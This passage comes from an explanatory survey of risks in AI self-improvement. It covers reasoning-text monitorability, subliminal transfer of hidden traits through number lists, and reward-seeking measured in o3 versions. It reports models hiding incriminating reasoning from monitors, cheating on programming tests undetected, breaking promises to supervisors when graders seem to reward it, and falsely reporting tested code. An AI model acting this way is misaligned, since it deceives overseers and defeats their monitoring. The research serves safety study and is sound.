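The penalty made certain words less likely, which can happen without any plan to hide something, so the result doesn't show that the model intended to deceive anyone. The run was also too small to show how large the effect would be in a leading model. The text left out some of the model's reasoning without having to become unreadable, and omissions are harder to notice than gibberish.

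### Ideas that people lack

Even clear and complete reasoning may be hard to follow if it relies on ideas that no person has had. Self-play makes this more likely, because the system develops its ideas without human examples. AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, doesn't write any reasoning, so its knowledge shows up only in its moves and in its activations, the numbers the network's units produce as it processes a position.

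Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, extracted concepts from AlphaZero's activations and tried to teach them to chess grandmasters. They represented each concept as a direction in activation space. For each concept, they looked for the simplest direction that separated the activations for the line of play AlphaZero chose from those for a line it searched but rejected.

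They then filtered the concepts. A concept had to be teachable, meaning that another AI agent that didn't know it could learn it and use it to choose better moves. It also had to be new to people, which they measured by

$$\min_{\beta}\Big\|v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i u_i^{h}\Big\|^2-\min_{\gamma}\Big\|v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i u_i^{a}\Big\|^2$$

uʰ are basic patterns of activation from human games, and uᵃ are those from AlphaZero's games. Each term is the error left after approximating v as closely as possible with k of these patterns, weighted by β or γ. A positive result means AlphaZero's patterns reproduce the concept better than the human ones. The researchers kept only concepts with a positive result for every k they tried, which removed 27.1% of those that had passed the teachability test.

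Four grandmasters each studied three or four concepts. They first solved four puzzles per concept without help, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's calculations, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

Together, the grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 before their lessons to 24 afterwards. In one puzzle, the natural move was to develop a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first moved it to a different square, which provoked the opponent to advance a pawn, and then retreated it to the natural one. The pawn's advance weakened the opponent's king, which later let AlphaZero sacrifice its queen for two less valuable pieces. Provoking a weakness is a familiar idea, but people rarely give up a queen for a long-term advantage.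 The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

The study is small, and the fourth grandmaster improved by only one puzzle. The new puzzles may have been easier, and no comparison group practised on ordinary puzzles. Answers counted as correct if they matched AlphaZero's move. Still, the result suggests that people can learn some of what a self-taught system has discovered. We can't tell how much, because the researchers had already removed the concepts that another agent couldn't learn.

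The task was also easier in chess than it would be elsewhere, because quality of play can be measured and the students were among the best players in the world. An AI that surpassed every human researcher in biology might have no students close enough to its level, and nobody could check its new ideas by playing them out on a board.

### Right answers with wrong mechanisms

An AI agent can explain a discovery clearly and still be wrong about why it works. Eulig (2026), in *Position*, gave coding agents a physics simulator and asked whether the arrival times of light at a detector in ice could distinguish two kinds of particle, muons and electrons. In 4 of 20 runs with Claude Opus 4.6, and 3 of 8 runs with two other leading models, the agent got a result that looked right and defended it with incorrect physics.

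Three of the Claude agents wrongly concluded that electrons produce a sharper initial flash than muons. They had measured how much of the light arrived in roughly the first quarter of each event, which at a distance of 10 metres averaged 92% for electrons and 69% for muons. But muons produce the sharper flash, with an average of 37% of their light arriving in the first nanosecond, compared with 17% for electrons. Electron events contain much more light, so a few late arrivals stretch the length of the event, and most of the light then falls in the first quarter. By 25 metres, the difference the agents relied on had disappeared.

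Another agent rejected a false claim that Eulig had planted in its instructions, but then defended its method with claims that its own tables contradicted. So an agent can be honest about one piece of evidence and still be unreliable in the rest of its argument.

Eulig proposes testing each claim under conditions the agent did not study, which catches overly general ones. Recalculating the results with the correct measure catches the others. Together, the two checks flagged all seven cases, but the second works only if someone already knows the correct measure, which is unlikely for a new discovery.

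*EurekaBench* (2026), a test of scientific insight, found a similar weakness. Agents were very good at prediction, but often relied on untested assumptions and mistook better predictions for an understanding of the mechanism.

Neither study shows that self-training caused these mistakes. But a loop that checks only final answers would train the next model on the faulty explanations too, as STaR did when a guess happened to be right. Chen and colleagues therefore distinguish checking answers from checking the procedure that produced them. Checking procedures takes more work, but a corrected procedure can help with many later problems.

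### Why reasoning text is still useful

The main argument of Korbak and colleagues is that a model has to write down some of its reasoning for hard tasks. The argument rests on the design of the transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all leading models. A transformer processes each token through a fixed number of layers, in order. A result from a late layer can get back to an early layer only through a token that the model writes.

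Suppose a network has 100 layers and each layer can do at most one step of a calculation. A calculation with 1,000 steps that each depend on the last then needs at least ten passes through the network, and the model has to carry results between passes in the text it writes. People can usually read that text, because pretraining gives models a strong tendency to use words as people do.

The most dangerous actions, such as secretly copying a model's weights to another computer, probably require this kind of extended reasoning. Monitors have already caught models writing "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a task. But only some of the reasoning has to appear in the text. If the incriminating step is short, the model could do it in its activations and write down only the harmless part. Researchers are also testing designs that do long reasoning entirely in activations, which would remove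 the need for text.

Later measurements give some reassurance about deliberate concealment. In *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought*, researchers gave models instructions about their reasoning, such as to think through a genetics problem without using the word "chromosome". Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied only 5% of the time. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* calls this limitation good because a model with little control over its reasoning text will struggle to remove signs of misbehaviour from it.

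Not every model has this limitation to the same degree, however. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro has more of this control than any current model. Nobody knew this when it was released because the test did not exist yet. The accidental penalty also shows that training can remove incriminating words whether or not a model could do so on request.

### Ways to keep reasoning readable

The simplest remedy is to avoid rewarding or penalising what a model writes in its reasoning. Google follows this rule and gave its accident as an example of why. Korbak and colleagues also want developers to measure how easily a monitor can use the reasoning, publish the results, and consider going back to an earlier version of a model if training makes its reasoning harder to monitor.

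Not rewarding or penalising the reasoning text avoids teaching a model to hide things, but the text can still drift and become hard to read, as R1-Zero's did when its reward covered only the answer and the basic format. DeepSeek's language reward corrected the style without penalising admissions of cheating, which seems safer than what happened at Google. The reward could still affect coverage, so developers would have to test for that.

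Anwar and colleagues propose rewarding reasoning that is informative about the output. For each prompt x, the model writes n pairs of a chain of thought z and an output o, and pair i earns

$$r_i=\frac{1}{|o_i|}\left[\log p(o_i\mid x,z_i)-\log\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}p(o_i\mid x,z_k)\right]$$

where |oᵢ| is the length of the output. Suppose there are four pairs, and an output has a probability of 80% after its own reasoning but 10% after each of the others. The average is 27.5%, so the reward is positive. If the output is equally likely after all four, the reasoning gives no information about it and the reward is zero. A separate penalty discourages the model from changing which outputs follow a given text, because otherwise it could raise its reward by inventing a private code.

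This recovered 56% of the score that GPT-OSS-120B had lost through shorter reasoning, while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. The researchers also used it on a small model that had learned to cheat on programming tests without alerting a monitor. The share of cheating that the monitor caught rose from 1.4% to 37.4%, with only slightly more false alarms, but nearly two-thirds of the cheating still went undetected.

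Developers can also reward solutions that a weaker model can check. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, argue that reasoning models should be tested on how well weaker models can use their reasoning, since weaker models increasingly monitor and learn from stronger ones. In 2024 OpenAI researchers trained a model to write solutions to school mathematics problems that a weaker model could verify, and people also became better at checking them. But a strong model may learn to persuade the checker instead. In mathematics, an answer key can prevent this by rejecting wrong solutions, however convincing, but most research has no answer key. If the reward covers only the finished solution, the private reasoning behind it can still become harder to read.

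Studying activations is the only one of these remedies that could work on a system like AlphaZero, because it doesn't depend on what a model writes. Researchers can also use it to test directly whether a concept matters. When Schut and colleagues strengthened a known chess concept in AlphaZero's activations, the network solved more of the puzzles that required it. But their method assumes that each concept corresponds to a single direction in the activations, so it may miss concepts that don't. Someone also has to work out what each direction means, which in chess required some of the best players in the world. Korbak and colleagues think that turning research on activations into reliable tools for overseeing language models will take further breakthroughs.

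## What hidden traits pass from a model to its successors?

People might understand everything a model writes and still be unable to tell what the text would teach another model. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues showed that a model with a particular preference can pass it on through plain lists of numbers, an effect they called subliminal learning. This matters for self-improvement because each model in a loop learns from text that an earlier one wrote.

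### Teaching a preference with numbers

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5, an open model with 7 billion weights:

1. They gave the model a system prompt, meaning standing instructions that come before the user's message. It told the model to love a certain animal, such as the wolf, and to think about it all the time. This model was the teacher.
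2. The teacher continued lists of random three-digit numbers, such as 378, 232, 489, 550.
3. A filter removed every answer that contained anything except numbers and separators, and the researchers kept 10,000 of the rest.
4. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on these lists. The student never saw the instruction about the animal.

They then asked the student about its favourite animal in 50 ways, 100 times each. Wolves appeared in 8.9% of its answers before training on the numbers and in up to 50.4% afterwards.

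Cloud and colleagues also passed traits on through computer code and written reasoning. In their experiments, the teacher and student had to share a starting model or at least behave alike. Number lists from an unrelated model mostly did not pass on its traits.

### Why a shared starting model matters

A model uses the same weights for many purposes, so a change made for one purpose can affect others. Suppose a model has a single weight, *w*. The strength of its preference for owls is *w*, and the number it tends to write is 2*w*. Training the teacher to prefer owls more strongly raises *w* from 1.0 to 1.1, so its number rises from 2.0 to 2.2. A student that starts with *w* at 1.0 and learns to write 2.2 must also raise *w* to 1.1, which gives it the same preference for owls. If separate weights controlled owls and numbers, learning to copy the number would not change the student's preference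 for owls.

Cloud and colleagues proved a general version of this, which Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, summarise. In a simplified form, let *d* be the small change that training made to the teacher's weights, and let the matrix *J* describe how the output for some input responds to each weight. A student with the same starting weights takes one small step, of size η, towards copying the teacher's output. Its weights then change by about

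$$s=\eta\,J^{\top}J\,d,\qquad\text{so}\qquad s\cdot d=\eta\,\lVert J\,d\rVert^2\ \ge 0$$

The product s·d is positive when the student's weights move in the same general direction as the teacher's did. It can't be negative, whether the input is about owls or numbers. This guarantee no longer holds for a student with different starting weights, because its *J* is different. The theorem also covers only a small step and doesn't determine how far the student moves, so it can't be used to predict whether anyone would notice the trait.

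### How dependable the effect is

Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning is a side effect of a cheap training method called LoRA (low-rank adaptation). LoRA leaves each grid of original weights W₀ fixed and trains a small addition to it:

$$W=W_0+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

B and A are two thin grids of numbers, α sets the size of the change, and the rank *r* sets how complex the change can be. For a grid of 4,000 by 4,000 weights, rank 8 means training 64,000 numbers instead of 16 million. The student mentioned wolves in 1.0% of answers at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 22.0% at rank 256. When the researchers trained all the weights, the effect disappeared. A plausible explanation is that a small addition, unlike a large one, cannot learn the number patterns separately from the preference.

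Nief and colleagues also found the effect only with low-rank training, but they regard this as part of how the effect works, not as an artifact. If they are right, training runs that change all the weights are much less exposed. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service trains models, so the results Cloud and colleagues got with GPT-4.1 don't settle whether the effect depends on low-rank training.

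The effect also depends on the system prompt. This is how often students trained at rank 32 mentioned wolves:

| System prompt in training | Tested as Qwen | Tested as ChatGPT | Tested with no prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen…" | 50.4% | 19.9% | 12.9% |
| "You are ChatGPT…" | 0.7% | 95.7% | 13.0% |
| None | 2.3% | 18.8% | 16.0% |

The student in the second row almost always mentioned wolves under one prompt and almost never under another. Someone who tested it only as Qwen would conclude that it likes wolves less than an untrained model does.

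Other work from 2026 suggests that traits can pass through ordinary text as well as numbers. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), student models learned from a teacher's faithful paraphrases of ordinary text. The students' preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the text had nothing to do with dolphins, and by 18.1 points when it contradicted the preference. Removing text that mentions a trait therefore doesn't reliably stop a model from passing it on. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student may instead pick up a trait related to the teacher's, so a test for the teacher's exact trait can miss what the student learned.

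Nor does the teacher have to write the training text. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a student wrote its own answers and a judge model with a hidden preference only scored them. Under GRPO, the student's preference *m* changes roughly in proportion to

$$\operatorname{Cov}\left(A_i,\ \frac{\partial\log p_i}{\partial m}\right)$$

Here Aᵢ is the advantage answer i gets from the judge's score. The other term is how much more likely the student would be to write that answer if its preference were slightly stronger. When the judge gives slightly higher scores to answers that a stronger preference would make more likely, the covariance is positive and the preference grows, even if no answer mentions it. The researchers detected no transfer when they built the judge on another model, because that judge favoured different strings of text. In many self-improvement loops, however, the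 judge is a copy of the student.

### Gain per round

A flaw that survives one round of training might grow or fade over many. Let b₀ be the size of a bias at the start, and let the gain *g* be the factor by which each round multiplies it. After k rounds, the bias is

$$b_k=g^k\,b_0$$

With a gain of 1.2, the bias grows about sixfold in ten rounds, so a mistake in 2% of answers would spread to about 12%. With a gain of 0.8, the bias falls to about a tenth of its original size. These figures illustrate the idea and are not measurements.

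Vo and colleagues measured how one trait changed over ten rounds of training. They trained a teacher on 90 questions and answers that named the owl, had it write 30,000 number lists, and filtered out everything except digits and punctuation. They trained a fresh copy of the original model on the lists, then had that student write the lists for the next fresh copy, and so on. When asked to choose an animal, the teacher mentioned owls every time. In three such chains, the first students did so in 55.6% of answers and the tenth in 21.1%. The original model never did in 300 attempts.

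The average gain in the rounds after the first was therefore about 0.9. It rose from 0.86 in the earlier rounds to 0.93 in the later ones, so the trait was fading more slowly, but ten rounds are too few to tell whether it would eventually disappear. The researchers picked the teachers for two of the three chains because most of those teachers' lists passed the filter, so other chains might lose the trait sooner.

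A student could also carry the trait without showing it in its answers. When the researchers removed the default system prompt, none of the tenth students' 180 answers mentioned owls, but their activations had still shifted in the same direction as the teachers'. The researchers then added each student's own shift to the activations of the original model, again without the prompt. At the greatest strength reported, the original model mentioned owls in 19% of answers on average across the three chains. Adding shifts from two control models produced no mentions of owls.

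A bias grows from one model to the next only if the choice of training data favours it. Suppose a student inherits a fraction ρ of its teacher's bias, and the choice of data multiplies the bias by σ. Each round then multiplies the bias by ρσ. If ρ is 0.9, the bias grows only when σ is above 1.11. If σ is 1.2, the bias grows by 8% each round and doubles in nine rounds. The owl experiment's filter checked only the format of the lists, so there is no obvious reason it would have favoured owls. A judge that shares the model's mistakes could push σ above 1, while an answer key that rejects them would push it below 1.

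So far there is little evidence of such growth. Vo and colleagues describe a study by Roe and colleagues of seven traits, which usually faded or held steady over repeated rounds. In the rare runs where a trait grew, the model's writing got worse, which would make the problem easier to notice. But both studies started each round from the original model, and a loop that keeps training the latest version could behave differently.

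### What training selects for

A model can also acquire a trait that no earlier model had, because training rewards it. One example is reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what the grader will reward and acts on that. Meinke (2026) distinguishes this from reward hacking in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*. A reward-seeking model that could cheat on a programming test might behave as intended, but only because a grader would probably notice the cheating.

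Ordinary tests can't detect reward-seeking when the grader rewards what the developer wants. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, therefore gave two copies of a model opposite beliefs. They fine-tuned one copy on made-up documents claiming that graders reward finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders value honesty, and the other on documents claiming the reverse. They used documents instead of a prompt because a model might recognise a prompt as a test or not believe it.

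They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. In one test, the model could finish a task only by breaking a promise to its supervisor:

| Version of o3 | Breaks the promise if it believes graders reward finishing | Breaks the promise if it believes graders reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

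Whether the late version was honest depended largely on what it believed the grader wanted. Across 14 coding tests, later versions also increasingly followed the grader's supposed style preferences, such as which kind of loop to write. When the documents described conflicting preferences between users and developers and didn't mention graders, the models' choices changed comparatively little during training. The reinforcement learning seems to have made o3 more sensitive to graders in particular, not to authority in general.

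These versions of o3 were unfinished, and safety training might change the result. The pattern also may not hold for every model. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more common. The framework is meant to identify the pressures that favour unwanted traits, so that developers can deal with the cause.

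One such pressure may be variety. An earlier forum post, *Physics of RL*, hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, and uses a toy model to explain why. Suppose an AI model gets 100 units of practice, and 5% of what it learns about a general strategy in one environment carries over to each of the others. In a single environment, a local trick and a general strategy both get 100 units. If the developer spreads the practice over 100 environments, each local trick gets 1 unit. The general strategy gets about 6 units in each environment, 1 from direct practice and 0.05 from each of the other 99. Working out what the grader rewards is useful almost everywhere, so it could gain the same advantage over local tricks.

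The toy model assumes that thinking about reward helps with the tasks on average, and by the post's own account several of its other assumptions are unrealistic. Variety should also favour harmless general skills. One commenter's example is arithmetic, which carries over well and has nothing to do with seeking reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family of motives that training might favour, and says it is far from certain that any will arise.

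Developers want varied practice to keep a self-improving model learning. SPADE, for example, has a model write new environments for itself. This variety prevents the model's skills from narrowing, but it might also favour reward-seeking.

### Tracing a behaviour to its source

Suppose a new model reports that it has tested its code when it hasn't. It may have learned this from people who exaggerated in online discussions, or from an earlier model's made-up test results. A judge may have given higher scores to confident reports. Or an AI agent may have edited the training code in a way that removed the records of real tests, leaving examples in which a model reports results without running anything.

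Each cause needs a different remedy. Deleting the earlier model's reports won't help if the judge keeps rewarding new ones, and replacing the judge won't restore the missing records. The causes can also combine over several rounds. A judge might reward false reports in the second round, and the model's own data might pass the habit to its successors long after the developer replaces the judge.

The most direct way to find the cause is to retrain the model, leaving out one possible cause at a time. If there are four possible causes and they may interact, testing every combination takes 16 training runs, which no company would do with its largest model. A smaller model is cheaper to retrain but may not develop the same behaviour.

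Researchers can also look for traces inside the model. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares a model's activations before and after fine-tuning on a narrow subject. The difference reveals a good deal about the training data, even on the first few words of random text, and adding it to the model's activations makes the model produce text similar to that data. Developers could use this comparison to see what changed in a round, but only if they kept the earlier version. It wouldn't show whether a person or a model wrote the data, and training on many subjects may leave less readable traces.

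### Comparing the remedies

Developers could narrow the search for a trait's source by recording which model wrote each training example, which judge scored it and which version of the code used it. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* suggests tracking the origin of data and testing the model that wrote it, since inspecting the text is not enough. But records only identify possible sources; they don't show what an example teaches. They are also incomplete for web text, because much of the model-written material there is unlabeled.

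Subliminal learning mostly depends on a shared starting model, so using a different one for the student or judge makes it less likely. Traits may still pass, since Vo and colleagues cite work in which ordinary language carried a trait between models with different designs. Using a different starting model may also make training less effective, because Singh and colleagues suggest that models learn more easily from text that resembles their own.

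Fresh human data could dilute a bias. If a share *a* of each round's data comes from people without the bias, and the bias falls in proportion, the gain becomes (1−*a*)*g*. A gain of 1.2 then drops below 1 once such people supply more than a sixth of the data. This calculation is optimistic for subliminal traits, because Vo and colleagues say it is still unknown whether mixing data from several sources weakens them. Human text also has its own biases.

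Of these remedies, only testing between rounds can catch a flaw regardless of its source. It also lets a developer return to an earlier version before the flaw reaches the next one. But testers have to know what to look for and which prompts would reveal it. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) points out that earlier methods of detecting and preventing subliminal learning require knowing the trait in advance. A reward-seeking model is even harder to catch, because it may pass a test by working out what the testers want. Tests therefore need to vary the prompt and the model's beliefs about the grader, as well as the questions.

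### Self-made data that improves conduct

The same methods can pass on good traits. Constitutional AI already trains a model on its own answers after it has revised them using written principles. In 2026 OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning on realistic situations that call for traits such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction improved a model's behaviour well beyond those situations.

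OpenAI did not publish the training data, so Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, tried to reproduce the result with synthetic data. They trained the open model GPT-OSS-20B for 100 steps, with 16 answers to each of 32 prompts per step. The model behaved better in subjects that the training had not covered and was harder to corrupt by asking it to play a bad character. The gains were much weaker on two other models. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their data was not good enough for those models, which also had less room to improve.

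This is encouraging because about 51,000 of a model's own answers is very little data by the standards of modern training. But a reward-seeking model could also learn to act truthfully wherever it expects a grader to reward truthfulness. To test for this, researchers could give the trained model documents claiming that graders reward dishonesty, as Højmark and colleagues did with o3, and see whether it still tells the truth.
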